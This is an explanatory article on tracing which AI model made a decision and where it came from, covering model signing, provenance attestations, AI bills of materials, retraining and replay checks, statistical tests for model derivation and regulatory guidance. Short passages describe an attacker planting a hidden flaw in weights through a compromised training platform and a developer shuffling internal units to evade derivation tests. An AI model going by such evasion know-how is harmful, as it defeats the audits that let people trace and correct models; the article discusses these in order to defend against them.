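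HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the format, names Google's Kaggle as another hub adopting it. But Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 study of Hugging Face that found provenance metadata widely incomplete and rarely signed. OpenSSF has proposed that hubs sign models during upload and display a "signed" status. This would protect a model from changes after upload, but a publisher who had downloaded a tampered base model could still upload it and get it signed.

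### How in-toto and SLSA record lineage

An OMS signature identifies the files that someone signed, but not the code and data that produced them. To identify those, the lender needs an attestation, which is a signed statement about an artefact. The open-source framework in-toto gives attestations a standard structure, with a subject identified by a digest and a predicate that contains the claim. OMS uses the same structure for its list of files.

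SLSA, pronounced "salsa", stands for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. It is a set of guidelines that includes a standard predicate for describing how a build system produced something. In SLSA's format, the main fields for version 7 might contain:

| Field | Content for version 7 |
|---|---|
| subject | credit-risk, version 7, with root hash 9f2b61...c04e |
| resolvedDependencies | the commit of the training code and the digest of the loan data |
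| builder.id | the lender's training platform |

If the data scientist asks the platform to train from the "main" branch, the attestation can record the exact commit that "main" pointed to, just as a prediction log should record the version that "champion" pointed to. Ideally the platform writes and signs the attestation, so she can't change it afterwards.

Attestations can form a chain. Suppose PaySoft makes the lender's payslip reader by fine-tuning a base model (training it further) on payslips. PaySoft's attestation lists the base model's digest as an input, and the base model's attestation has the same digest as its subject. An investigator can match these digests to trace the payslip reader to the base model and then to the base model's data, even if someone has renamed a model.

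A merged model can have several parents, and SLSA can record all of them because its field for inputs is a list. Cesarano and Monperrus therefore seem to overstate their objection that in-toto and SLSA were designed for software with a single parent. They are more convincing when they argue that the formats do not represent policy decisions. Suppose the lender trained three candidates and chose version 7 because of a rule about its error rate. A build attestation describes how the platform produced version 7, but the lender would need another statement to record the rule and the choice.

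SLSA also describes an attestation for software that a company brings in from outside. It identifies who fetched the package, from where and on which platform. The lender could keep a similar record when it downloads the payslip reader, which would help if PaySoft later deleted its account.

Package repositories already publish attestations. For version 0.3.0 of the signing library, PyPI displays the package's digest, source commit and the automated workflow that published it. Models have lagged behind packages, and in September 2025 the Coalition for Secure AI described signed provenance for models as a goal for future releases of the same library.

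In a discussion among the library's developers, ralphbean asked whether the model's signature should also cover its other attestations. Keeping them separate is more practical because a validator can add a test result later without anyone having to sign the model files again. The signature and the test result can both refer to the same root hash.

### Five manifests in SLAI T-Rex

The team behind *SLAI T-Rex* built a simpler chain from the manifests that its five stages saved, both beside their output and in a central registry. The manifests are linked as follows:

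| Stage | What the manifest records | Link to the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| First round of training | settings, file paths and software environment | none |
| Second round of training | the same, for the new run | the folder it loaded from matches the folder where the first round saved |
| File conversion | model ID, training run, checkpoint and output folder | the converter records the source run and checkpoint |
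| Deployment | deployment ID, model path, served name and address | the launch script reads the manifest beside the weights |
| Evaluation | test results and IDs from the earlier stages | the user supplies the deployment manifest |

The team identifies a model by the manifest stored with its weights, not by the server's name or address. The team can therefore serve successive versions under the same name and still tell which one produced a result.

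Every link also has a confidence level. "Exact_manifest" means a later stage read the earlier stage's manifest, while "path_match" means only that the folder paths agree. "Missing" means there isn't enough information to make the link. A fourth level, for links inferred from logs, is reserved for future use. With these labels, an auditor can give a direct record more weight than a guess.

The links depend on folders, which is their weak point. The manifest fields described in the report include no digests or signatures. If someone had overwritten the first round's checkpoint before the second round began, the paths would still have matched. Even an "exact_manifest" link would still match after the weights changed if the old manifest stayed in the folder.

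Adding digests would not take long. The largest model in the project has 1.6 trillion weights, or 3.2 TB at two bytes each. At the speeds measured on the larger computer in the signing benchmark, hashing it would take 7 to 45 minutes if the storage could supply data fast enough.

The evaluation link is also optional. If the user doesn't supply a deployment manifest, the tests still run, but nobody can automatically trace the scores to particular weights. The lender then couldn't reliably tell what version 7 was tested on. A stricter system would not publish scores without the link.

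The team can also register old runs from surviving configuration files. This is better than leaving the runs out, but some files may be missing or may have been edited since the run. An investigator should give such an entry less weight than a manifest that the training job wrote when it finished.

### Bills of materials in SPDX and CycloneDX

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 1,000 instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, which developers had used to train Stable Diffusion and other image generators. The observatory recommended withdrawing models trained on the dataset where feasible. But as Cesarano and Monperrus point out, no software connected the dataset to the models derived from it, so nobody could produce a complete list of them.

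A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a system's components. If every image generator had come with one that named its training datasets, a company could have searched for LAION-5B and found which of the generators it was using had been trained on it.

The two main formats are SPDX, from the Linux Foundation, and CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP. Both began with ordinary software and now cover models and datasets. In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published *SBOM for AI*, which recommends what to include, whichever format a company uses. The most useful fields for tracing a model are:

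| Information | G7 guidance | SPDX 3 | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | name, identifier, version, hash value and hash algorithm | an AI package with a name, version and hash | a component of type "machine-learning-model" with a name, version and hashes |
| Parent models | lineage, within the model description | a "descendantOf" relationship | "ancestors", within the component's pedigree |
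| Datasets | name, identifier, hash and provenance | dataset packages, with "trainedOn" and "testedOn" relationships | datasets listed in the model card |

The edition of SPDX that became an international standard dates from 2021, before SPDX had fields for AI. A supplier who promises "ISO-standard SPDX" may therefore provide a file with no proper place to describe a model's training data.

The G7 guidance suggests describing a model's parent in the same field as the model's abilities and limitations, which doesn't require the parent's digest. A supplier could write "based on Llama", which describes dozens of models. SPDX and CycloneDX are better here because the parent can have its own entry and digest.

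MLflow's dataset digest may cover only the first 10,000 loans, so the lender should check what it covers before copying it into a hash field in the bill of materials. For a hosted model, the lender has no files to hash. Under the G7 guidance, authors should mark the value as unknown in such cases, which is more honest than leaving it out.

Someone other than the model's producer can write a bill of materials, even long after training. The guidance therefore recommends recording who wrote it, when and at what stage, and having the author sign it. If the lender compiled a list for version 7 in September from old notes, those fields would keep readers from mistaking it for a record from February.

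The guidance recommends 50 elements in seven groups, although Friedman and Leiserson (2026), in *Driving AI Transparency*, count 48. They criticise the guidance for calling the elements "minimum" while stating that none is mandatory. They also find some elements, such as "security controls", too open-ended for companies to fill in consistently. The second criticism matters more in practice, because two suppliers can both complete a vague field and still give the lender nothing it can compare. Digests avoid this problem because the lender can check whether they match.

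Friedman and Leiserson describe practical use of AI bills of materials as "nascent". By June 2026, several companies were selling tools to create them, at least two open-source projects existed, and more than one major contractor claimed to be using them internally. There was still no broad agreement on what every bill should contain. The lender can ask PaySoft for one in its contract, but should specify the fields it needs.

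### A valid signature on a bad model

Suppose the data scientist accidentally removes all self-employed borrowers from the training data, and version 7 then treats self-employed applicants unfairly. The lender signs it anyway, and both checks pass every time the service loads the model because nobody has changed the files.

The Coalition for Secure AI accepts that a signature does not guarantee a model's performance, fairness or robustness, but says that producers can also sign other claims, such as a test score, and that users can refuse models without them. The lender could require a signed test result for self-employed applicants before it loads any version of credit-risk. This would have caught the error only if someone had thought to test for it.

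The coalition goes too far when it claims that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability". A signature may help the lender show that nobody tampered with version 7 after release, but it would also help the applicant show that the unfair model was the one the lender meant to use.

Google states that its approach assumes a trustworthy training infrastructure. If an attacker gains control of the training platform and plants a hidden flaw in the weights, the platform will sign them as usual. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that SLSA and in-toto only shift the required trust to whoever issues the attestation. Retraining the model and comparing digests wouldn't expose the attack, since even a run without tampering gives different weights.

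The coalition replies that attackers who want to hide their involvement must compromise several systems, such as the one that creates the model and the one that signs it. That is true if they change the files after the lender signs them, but attackers who change the files earlier can let the lender sign the altered version, without compromising the signing system.

Cesarano and Monperrus suggest a more promising defence, which is to reduce how much of the process users must take on trust. Steps such as preprocessing and file conversion can give identical results each time, so a second team can repeat them and compare digests. For the training step, investigators could instead repeat the run and check whether the new model behaves similarly, or use special hardware to attest which program ran. Neither method yet works at the scale of the largest models, but the lender could easily retrain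 a small credit model and compare its scores with those of version 7.

### False statements and undeclared parents

A signed statement can be false even if nobody has stolen the key. Suppose the lender signs a statement that version 7 was 91% accurate on loans outside its training data, when half of the test loans were in that data. The signature proves that the lender made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, so it will pass verification whether the data scientist lied or made a mistake.

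The coalition's answer is what it calls the claimant model, in which users decide whose statements to trust and lose trust in a person or company that makes a false one. This suits companies that choose between suppliers, if they discover the false statement. It does little for a loan applicant, who can't choose which model her lender uses and never sees the model's attestations.

Signing still helps her, because if the lender admits in September that the accuracy figure was wrong, it can't claim that it reported a different one in February. An independent validator could also repeat the test and sign its own result for the same root hash, which would give a court two statements about the same files from parties with different interests.

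An undeclared parent is harder to detect. Suppose PaySoft fine-tunes a base model whose licence forbids commercial use, then signs the result as entirely its own work. Fine-tuning changes the weights, so their digest no longer matches the base model's. PaySoft's signature is valid, and its bill of materials is correctly formatted but doesn't list the base model. Since OMS signatures are separate files, PaySoft can omit the base model's signature.

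The coalition recommends signature chaining, in which each developer verifies the parent model's signature and refers to it when signing the new model. This lets an honest developer document a model's history, and the lender can reject any model without such a chain. But PaySoft could still claim to have trained its model from scratch. An attestation from an independent training platform would be more convincing, because the platform could record which files the training job loaded. PaySoft would then have to deceive the platform as well as the lender.

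PaySoft may also have honest reasons to stay silent. Cesarano and Monperrus note that licences can forbid a company from disclosing its training data, that training methods can be trade secrets, and that disclosure can increase legal liability. They propose attestations that reveal only what the recipient needs, such as whether a model has any parent with a non-commercial licence. They expect that regulators or customers will have to insist on some disclosures. The lender can insist on them before it buys the payslip reader, while PaySoft could still lose the sale.

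## What an investigation can establish when version records are missing

The applicant complains in September about the refusal of 3 March. Suppose the lender has neither a signed manifest nor a digest for the model it used that day. Its log contains her application, her score of 612 and the name "champion", but the retraining job has since overwritten the February weights. The lender must still answer the four accountability questions about her refusal.

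### What each missing record leaves unanswered

| Missing record | Unanswered question | What the applicant can't find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Which model made this decision? | how the model arrived at 612, even if the lender knows its version number |
| Resolved version | Which model made this decision? | whether version 7 or version 8 scored her |
| Dataset | How was that model made? | whether the training data left out borrowers like her |
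| Test report | What was it tested on? | whether the model had worked for borrowers like her |
| Approval | Who approved it? | who has to explain why the model went into service |

The resolved version matters most, because without it staff can't tell which test report and approval apply. They can sometimes recover the other missing information. The credit officer may remember approving version 7, or an old email may have the test report attached. But a person's memory is poor evidence after six months, especially if that person may be to blame.

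Staff should first look for another copy of the model. A scoring server may have kept one on its own disk, and nightly backups may include it. For example, a lender checking which model scored an applicant might find a file called model.bin in a backup of server A from the right date, 1 March. If the lender's scripts give every model that name, staff still have to test whether this one produced her score.

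### Retraining the model

If staff find no copy, they can rerun the February training code on the February data, but they will probably get a slightly different model. Cesarano and Monperrus give three reasons: the order in which graphics processors schedule work, the rounding of numbers, and the training library's choice between ways of doing the same calculation.

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of the additions. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers at a time, in an order that can change from run to run. These tiny differences grow over millions of training steps.

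Retraining a simple credit model on one processor core, with the same seed and libraries, can reproduce its weights exactly, so Cesarano and Monperrus's description of training as "inherently non-reproducible" is too strong for small models. Retraining is therefore worth trying if the lender logged a digest of the weights in March. A matching digest would show that staff had recovered the original weights, but a mismatch would be inconclusive.

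Even without a digest, retraining can show whether the February procedure would usually have refused her. Staff could train 20 models that differ only in their random seed and score her application with each. If all 20 scores lead to refusal, the original refusal probably followed from the data and settings. If nine lead to approval, the refusal depended largely on chance, and the lender may find that hard to defend.

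This works only if the lender knows which data, code and settings it used in February. For ordinary software, a company that loses its build log can usually get a new log by rebuilding the program. Cesarano and Monperrus argue that this isn't possible for a trained model, so the original record is "the only authoritative account of how a checkpoint came to be". If the data scientist writes down the February settings from memory in September, a new run can't confirm that she remembered them correctly.

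### Replaying old applications

Staff can test the model file from the backup by scoring old applications again and comparing the results with the scores in the log. This requires saved applications, the original preprocessing code and a model that still runs.

One clear mismatch rules the file out, provided the rest of the system is the same. Small differences don't count, because the software that runs a model can slightly change its results even when the weights are identical. A score of 612.0001 instead of 612 is probably harmless, but 625 is not. Cesarano and Monperrus also warn that operators often run a quantised copy of a model, which stores the weights less precisely, under the original name. The file in the registry may then differ from the one that made the decisions.

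Staff also have to choose the right applications to replay. On 3 March, server A was using version 7 and server B version 8. If staff replayed all of that day's applications through version 7, many scores wouldn't match, and staff might reject the right file. If the log shows which server handled each application, staff should test each server's applications separately.

Suppose that they replay 3,000 applications and every score matches. The file could still differ from the original in ways that those 3,000 people didn't reveal. If the two models disagree about a share *p* of all applicants, the probability that *n* randomly chosen applicants all match is:

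(1 − *p*)ⁿ

Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If staff find no mismatch in *n* representative cases, they can say with 95% confidence that the models disagree about fewer than 3/*n* of all applicants. For 3,000 matches, the limit is about 0.1%. If the true disagreement rate were higher, 3,000 straight matches would happen less than 5% of the time.

Matching decisions on all 3,000 replayed applications don't prove that the files are the same. If a lender scores 200,000 people a year, the models could still disagree on up to 200 of them, and the applicant may be one. She scored eight points below the cut-off, where a small change in the weights is most likely to change the decision. If only 100 of the replayed applications scored close to the cut-off, the models could disagree on up to about 3% of people like her.

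The cases must also be representative. Some lenders delete refused applications sooner than approved ones, so by September the log may contain mostly approved applications. Thousands of matches among those would be little evidence about refusals.

If one of the 3,000 scores clearly differs, the file isn't the original, but it may still be a useful substitute because the upper limit on the disagreement rate rises only to about 0.16%. The lender could use the file to study how the original treated self-employed applicants, as long as it tells the applicant that this is a different model.

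The 3/*n* rule is for large samples, but the exact formula also works for a sample as small as the 20 retrained models. If all 20 refuse her, up to 14% of the models that the same procedure could produce might still have approved her.

Staff should compare scores rather than decisions, since two quite different models can approve the same people. For the simplest models, the scores may be enough to recover the weights without any file. If the score is a weighted sum of 30 facts plus a constant, 31 sufficiently varied applications give enough equations to solve for the 30 weights and the constant. If the scores are rounded, staff would need more applications and could recover the weights only approximately. The method doesn't work for a large neural network, which has far too many weights.

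### Testing whether one model derives from another

A replay can show that a file behaves like the missing model, but not where the file came from. Suppose a rival accuses PaySoft of making the lender's payslip reader by fine-tuning the rival's model without permission. PaySoft may have no records, or may not want to show them. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites research that found more than 60% of models on Hugging Face have no documented parent.

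Researchers have developed statistical tests for cases where version records are missing. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that uses only the models' answers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) describes tests that compare the weights of two models. The method in *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest of the 2026 methods because it can find several ancestors and lets the user set an error rate in advance.

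| Test | Access needed | Models tested | Result | Main ways it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolić and colleagues | answers only | over 600, with up to 4 billion weights | 90–95% of reported links were real; found 80–90% of real links | poorly chosen comparison models, heavy modification, deliberate evasion |
| Zhu and colleagues | weights of both models | 21 models, in 210 pairs | found all 69 related pairs | misses distilled models; reordering the internal units defeats the main test |
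| Qiu and colleagues | answers only | 455, with up to 3 billion weights | listed both ancestors in 96% of cases with 50 candidates | can't name an ancestor outside the candidate pool |
| Bin Adil and Aamir | a sample of the weights | 15 models, 8 candidate parents | named all 13 scored parents; no false alarms in 107 unrelated pairs | misses distilled models and can't handle added layers |

To use Nikolić and colleagues' test, the rival would take three steps:

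1. It sends the same 3,000 short prompts to PaySoft's model, its own model and several unrelated models, called controls. The prompts have no obvious continuation, since almost any model would complete "To be or not to" with "be".
2. It compares only the first token of each answer, which is a word or part of a word, and calculates how often PaySoft's model agrees with each of the others.
3. It checks whether PaySoft's model agrees with the rival's significantly more often than with every control.

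Suppose PaySoft's model agrees with the rival's on 48% of prompts and with the closest control on 45%. With 1,000 prompts, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 9% of the time (a p-value of about 0.09), which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. With 3,000 prompts, the same gap gives a p-value of about 0.01.

However, more prompts don't always make the test more reliable. They also reveal weaker similarities, such as those between models trained on similar data, so a smaller share of the reported links are real. The choice of controls matters even more. With only four controls chosen at random, 55% of reported links were real for general-purpose models, and below 10% for a more varied collection. If the rival used general chatbots as controls, any two models that specialise in payslips might look related, so PaySoft should insist on controls that other companies trained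 for similar documents.

The test suits cases where investigators already suspect a particular parent model. When Nikolić and colleagues named the suspected parent in advance, almost every link the test reported was real. But a negative result is weak evidence that two models are independent. Zhu and colleagues found that the output of CodeLlama, which derives from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2's output than that of two independently trained models did.

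Zhu and colleagues' test matches similar internal units in two networks and measures how well their positions agree. The order of the units is arbitrary, because shuffling them along with their connections doesn't change the model's answers. Two models with separate random starting weights would therefore have similar units in the same positions only by chance. Fine-tuning usually leaves each unit recognisable and in its place, so the fifth unit of the fine-tuned model still resembles the fifth unit of the original.

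The test gave related pairs of models p-values too small for the computer's standard number format. It even linked a model to its parent after the model had been trained on another 750 billion tokens. It also linked Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, to Meta's Llama 2. The test's false-alarm rate is known exactly if training treats all units alike, as it usually does, so its result is better evidence than a similarity score alone.

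To check for false alarms, Zhu and colleagues trained two nearly identical models on the same data from different random starts. They applied four tests at four points in training. Only one of the 16 p-values was below 0.05, about what chance would produce.

PaySoft could defeat the main test by shuffling the units after fine-tuning. Zhu and colleagues built a second test for this case, which first works out which units correspond in the two models. It still recognised a related model after they had retrained individual layers from scratch, but its false-alarm rate has no mathematical guarantee. Neither test detects distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on another model's answers. The new model starts from its own random weights, so the tests classify it as independent, even though the rival might consider it a copy.

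The result also doesn't show which of two related models came first. Either could be the parent of the other, or both could derive from a third. The rival would need dated records to show that its model is the earlier one.

Qiu and colleagues address cases with many possible ancestors. Their method measures how much the model's answers differ from each candidate's. If the closest candidate is closer than chance would explain, the method adds it to a list of ancestors and repeats the test on the rest until no candidate passes. With enough prompts, the list should include every ancestor in the pool at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%.

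Testing candidate parent models together is better than testing each one separately. If each separate test had a 5% false-alarm rate, 50 independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 92% of the time. Qiu and colleagues' method was more accurate than the older test on a benchmark from Nikolić and colleagues' study with unrelated models added, especially when the pool of candidates contained no parent.

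Two of their other claims are weaker. They say rival methods lost recall, the share of derived models detected, because those methods flagged too many models that weren't derived. They may have confused recall with precision, since false alarms lower precision, not recall. They also propose using a high p-value as evidence that a model isn't derived from any candidate. But the p-value could be high because the test used too few prompts or the real parent wasn't in the pool. Their main experiments used 100,000 prompts, which could be expensive on a paid service.

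Bin Adil and Aamir's tool is the most practical if the weights are public, because it downloads only 100 to 300 MB of a 15 GB model. Its perfect score comes from a small sample, with no false alarms in 107 pairs and the correct parent identified in 13 out of 13 cases. By the formula used for the replays, the false alarm rate could still be as high as 2.8% and the miss rate as high as 21%. The tool can also estimate the proportions in which parent models were merged. For one merge with published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, it estimated 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291. However, the user has to supply the right candidate parents.

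Two other methods are less useful here. In *One Token Is Enough* (2026), a fingerprint based on single-token answers identified the right model family for 59.5% of 163 models, against 18.4% by chance. That is accurate enough to provide a lead, but not to support an accusation. The tests in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) give exact p-values without access to the suspect's weights, but the rival would need its own training data to run them and might have to disclose that data before an outsider could check the result.

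These tests wouldn't help the loan applicant much. They are for language models, and a credit model that the lender retrains from scratch has a new random start each time. Even for the payslip reader, a test can't show what data PaySoft added, how PaySoft tested the result or who approved it.

### The dispute over Solar Open 100B

In January 2026, a public dispute over a model's origin ended within three days, largely because the developer had kept its training records. The South Korean company Upstage had built the language model Solar Open 100B for a government programme that required teams to train their models from scratch. On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, head of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage had derived the model from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI.

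Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reports that Ko compared the models' LayerNorm weights, which rescale signals inside the network, and found a similarity of 96.8%. He used cosine similarity, which measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction. For numbers like these, a high value may mean very little. Two unrelated lists that both vary around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.18 have a cosine similarity of about 97%, mostly because they share the same average.

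The Pearson correlation subtracts each list's average first, so it would be close to zero for those two lists. Upstage used this measure and found no shared pattern, according to KoreaTechDesk. The statistician Lim Sung-bin also said that cosine similarity alone couldn't establish plagiarism.

On 2 January, Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, presented training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, while around 2,000 watched online. The model's error started high, as expected with random initial weights, and fell over three months of training. Ko apologised the next day and said he had gone public before checking further.

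Kim's statistics were less convincing than his records. According to Digital Today, he argued that the disputed weights made up only 0.0004% of the model, so the other 99.9996% was completely different. That doesn't follow, because Ko's figure covered only the disputed weights. KoreaTechDesk instead gives 0.0004% as the share of weights that matched.

South Korea's science ministry said it judged originality by whether a model started from random weights and whether its training could be fully traced. A weight test like Zhu and colleagues' can provide evidence about the starting weights, but only records can show how training proceeded. Upstage produced those records itself, so they needed checking too. Logs are easy to invent, but three months of consistent checkpoints would be much harder to fake because an outsider can run each one and measure its error. The ministry planned another round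 of verification.

In July 2025, an anonymous group called HonestAGI made a similar accusation against Huawei, reporting a correlation of 0.927 between weight patterns in Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 14B. Unrelated models typically scored 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei's research lab denied the claim a day later and said it had developed the model independently, according to Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). The group's analysis later disappeared from GitHub, and Bin Adil and Aamir complain that no neutral party could rerun it.

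Sometimes a developer admits where a model came from. In March 2026, after users noticed references to Kimi, the coding-tool company Cursor confirmed that it had built Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 (eWeek, *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*, 2026). A Cursor executive said the base model accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used to produce the final model. An outsider would need both companies' training records to check that figure.

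### Why the version matters if the lender is liable anyway

A lender might object that an investigation is unnecessary because it made the decision and is responsible for it, whichever model file it ran. It could apologise to the applicant, score her again with the current model and offer her a loan if she passes. For this applicant alone, that may be the quickest remedy, and she may prefer it to a long inquiry.

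Knowing who is responsible for a lending decision doesn't settle every legal claim. An applicant who says the lender discriminated against her may have to show that the model treated people like her worse, which is difficult if nobody can identify the model.

Finding the cause also depends on knowing the version. Suppose the lender changed the model, the preprocessing code and the cut-off within the same two weeks, and refusals rose. Cesarano and Monperrus describe a similar case, in which a system's answers get worse after three separate changes while its speed and error rates look normal. If the log identifies the version of all three components for each decision, staff can see which change coincided with the extra refusals; otherwise they may undo the wrong one.

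Other people may be entitled to a remedy too, but most of those affected won't complain because they don't know that anything went wrong. Suppose the lender refuses 50 people a day, and the February weights, which were in service for ten days, treated yearly income as monthly. If the lender's log records the resolved version, the lender can limit its review to the 500 refusals from those ten days; otherwise it may have to review every refusal since late February, about 10,000 by mid-September.

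The version also determines what the lender must fix. If the current model has the same fault, the lender should withdraw it. If the fault was in the payslip reader, the lender may be able to recover some of its costs from PaySoft, but only if it can show which release it was using.

Missing records can benefit the company that lost them. In US federal courts, a judge can tell jurors to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that lost them meant to deprive the other side of them. A scheduled job that overwrote the weights months before anyone complained would hardly show that intent. The applicant would then suffer much of the harm from the lender's poor record-keeping, unless a law makes the missing record a breach in itself.

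There is no settled procedure for such inquiries yet. In November 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, a report on a workshop with more than 400 participants. The report lists evidence collection and clearer responsibilities for developers, deployers and users among the areas for future work. "SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US federal agencies have used for AI since autumn 2026.

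### When a regulator orders a model destroyed

A stronger objection is that the lender can't keep everything because it may have a duty to delete some of it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has ordered companies to destroy models as well as the data behind them:

- In 2021, it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that it accused of misleading users about face recognition and keeping photos from deactivated accounts. The company had to delete those photos and any models it had developed with users' face data.
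- In 2022, WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed to destroy models built with data that its Kurbo weight-loss app had collected from children without proper parental consent.
- In a December 2023 settlement, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed to delete images from its in-store face-recognition system and any models built with them. It also had to tell other companies that held such material to delete it.

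A company needs lineage records to obey these orders, which limit what it may keep. Suppose a broker sold the lender 4,000 loan records that the broker had no right to share. If the lender knows that only versions 5 to 8 used them, it can destroy those four and keep the rest. Otherwise, it has to destroy every model that might have used them or risk leaving one in service. Everalbum had to confirm its deletions in a sworn statement, which would be risky for a company that didn't know which models had used the data.

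The FTC's orders cover models developed "in whole or in part" with the data, so the lender would also have to look for descendants. Nikolić and colleagues suggest using their test for a similar task, finding which of a company's models derive from a base model that turns out to be faulty. Such a test might find an undocumented fine-tuned copy, but it would be much less dependable for a distilled model, which arguably falls under the same wording. To trace a distilled model, the lender would need a record of which model's answers it was trained on.

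Retention locks make the conflict worse. If the lender locked version 7 in compliance mode for seven years, it couldn't obey a deletion order without closing its Amazon account. For models trained on personal data, a shorter lock or governance mode is safer, even though governance mode lets some staff delete evidence.

The order might also arrive while the applicant's complaint is still open. FTC orders often let a company keep material that a court or another law requires, so the lender should ask before destroying version 7. If it still has to destroy the model, it should first use it to rescore her application and a sample of others, and let her side examine the results.

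The lender can usually keep the rest of the record after it destroys the weights, because nobody can rebuild the model from its digest, its test scores or the name of its approver. If a copy of model.bin later turns up on a laptop, staff can use the digest to check whether it is the model they were supposed to have destroyed.

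## How the NIST AI Risk Management Framework treats traceability

So far, the lender has decided for itself which models and records to keep. A US company looking for guidance would probably start with NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The framework covers many of the records an investigator needs, but a lender could claim to follow it and still lose the weights of the model that scored the applicant.

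### A voluntary framework with four functions

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, writes standards and guidance but does not regulate companies. It wrote the framework under a 2020 act of Congress and released it on 26 January 2023 for voluntary use in any industry. Binding duties come from other sources, such as European law and bank supervisors.

The framework has four functions. Under GOVERN, an organisation sets its policies and decides who is responsible for what. Under MAP, it works out what a system is for and whom it could harm. Under MEASURE, it tests the system, and under MANAGE, it deals with the risks it has found, including those that appear after deployment. NIST divides the functions into 72 subcategories, each describing an outcome in a sentence or two, and organisations may choose among them.

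NIST's companion *AI RMF Playbook* suggests actions for each subcategory. It is also voluntary, and NIST invites organisations to borrow "as many – or as few" suggestions as they find useful.

### Accountability and transparency in the framework

NIST treats transparency as a condition of accountability. It wants people to have access to information about a system's design, its training data, how its developers trained it, and who decided to deploy it and when. This covers two of the four questions about the applicant's refusal: how the model was made and who approved it. MEASURE 2.1, a subcategory on test records, covers what the developers tested it on. The list does not include the remaining question, which model made this decision.

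One sentence in the NIST AI Risk Management Framework comes close to covering model traceability. It recommends maintaining the provenance of training data and helping to attribute a system's decisions to subsets of that data. For a loan applicant with a score of 612, this would mean showing which past loans lowered her score. That is much harder than logging a version number, and it requires first knowing which model scored her.

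In an appendix on how AI differs from ordinary software, NIST lists concerns about reproducibility and warns that changes during training, even unintended ones, can fundamentally alter a system's performance. It adds that developers do not subject AI systems to the same controls as traditional code. But it does not call for numbering models or keeping their files. None of the 72 subcategories in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) includes the word "version", "provenance" or "traceability".

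### Evidence from the registry

Several subcategories still bear on a deployed model, and a good registry could supply evidence for each:

| Subcategory | What NIST asks for | Evidence for the lender's models |
|---|---|---|
| GOVERN 1.6 | a way to inventory AI systems | a list of versions, with the dates each was in service |
| GOVERN 1.7 | procedures for retiring systems safely | retired versions, with digests and retention dates |
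| GOVERN 6.1 and 6.2 | policies on suppliers' risks, and plans for suppliers' failures | the payslip reader's attestation, and a registered substitute |
| MAP 4.1 and 4.2 | documented risks and controls for every component | a bill of materials with a digest for each component |
| MANAGE 3.1 and 3.2 | monitoring of suppliers' systems and pre-trained models | test results, each with the commit hash of the model tested |
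| MEASURE 2.8 | documented risks to transparency and accountability | prediction logs with the resolved version, and a named approval |
| MANAGE 4.1 to 4.3 | plans for monitoring, appeals, changes and incidents | a history of version and alias changes, with reasons |

The third column is stricter than anything in the framework. The Playbook's suggestions show that weaker records would also fit the wording in the second column.

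### Inventory and retirement

The NIST Playbook's chapter on the *Govern* function describes an inventory as an organised database of "artifacts" relating to a system or model. These are mostly documents and links, such as incident plans, source code links and contact details. The suggested fields don't include a version number, a digest or the address of the weights.

According to the Playbook, a useful inventory lets staff quickly answer questions such as "when was this model last refreshed?" For version 7, MLflow would still show the February date after the March overwrite. The date on the file in the bucket would be right, but it shows only the latest refresh. The applicant needs to know which weights were in service on 3 March, so the inventory has to keep a history.

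NIST evidently knew of tools for tracking model versions, since its references for the inventory subcategory include ModelDB, an early system of this kind. A company that reads only the suggested actions will miss that reference.

In GOVERN 1.7, on retirement, NIST comes closest to asking companies to keep old weights. It warns against deleting models indiscriminately because investigators may need them later. It suggests that organisations decide where and for how long to store retired models, and that they keep whatever someone would need to understand or run them, such as their predictions and intermediate inputs. If the lender followed this advice for version 7, its registry would list the version as retired, with a digest that matched a locked copy of the files.

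But the job replaced credit-risk's weights while the system stayed in service, so the lender's staff could reasonably think a policy on retirement didn't apply. A careful lender would write the policy to cover every version it replaces, even if the product keeps its name.

MANAGE 2.4 has a similar weakness. It covers switching off or replacing a system that behaves in ways its owner didn't intend. NIST's *Manage*, the Playbook's chapter on that function, includes a suggestion to "preserve materials for forensic, regulatory, and legal review". That is good advice once the lender discovers a fault, but by then the scheduled job may have overwritten the most important material several times.

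### Models from suppliers

The payslip reader falls under GOVERN 6, MAP 4 and MANAGE 3, which overlap a good deal.

GOVERN 6 calls for policies on suppliers' systems and a plan in case one fails. If a lender uses a hosted model to read payslips and the provider shuts it down, the lender needs a substitute, and its records should show when it switched. Otherwise, an investigator may blame the old model for a mistake that the new one made.

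This part of the Playbook contains one of its clearest requests for traceability, a question about whether the organisation has made the system auditable, for example through "traceability of the development process". NIST took the question from the *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI*, a checklist by an expert group that advised the European Commission.

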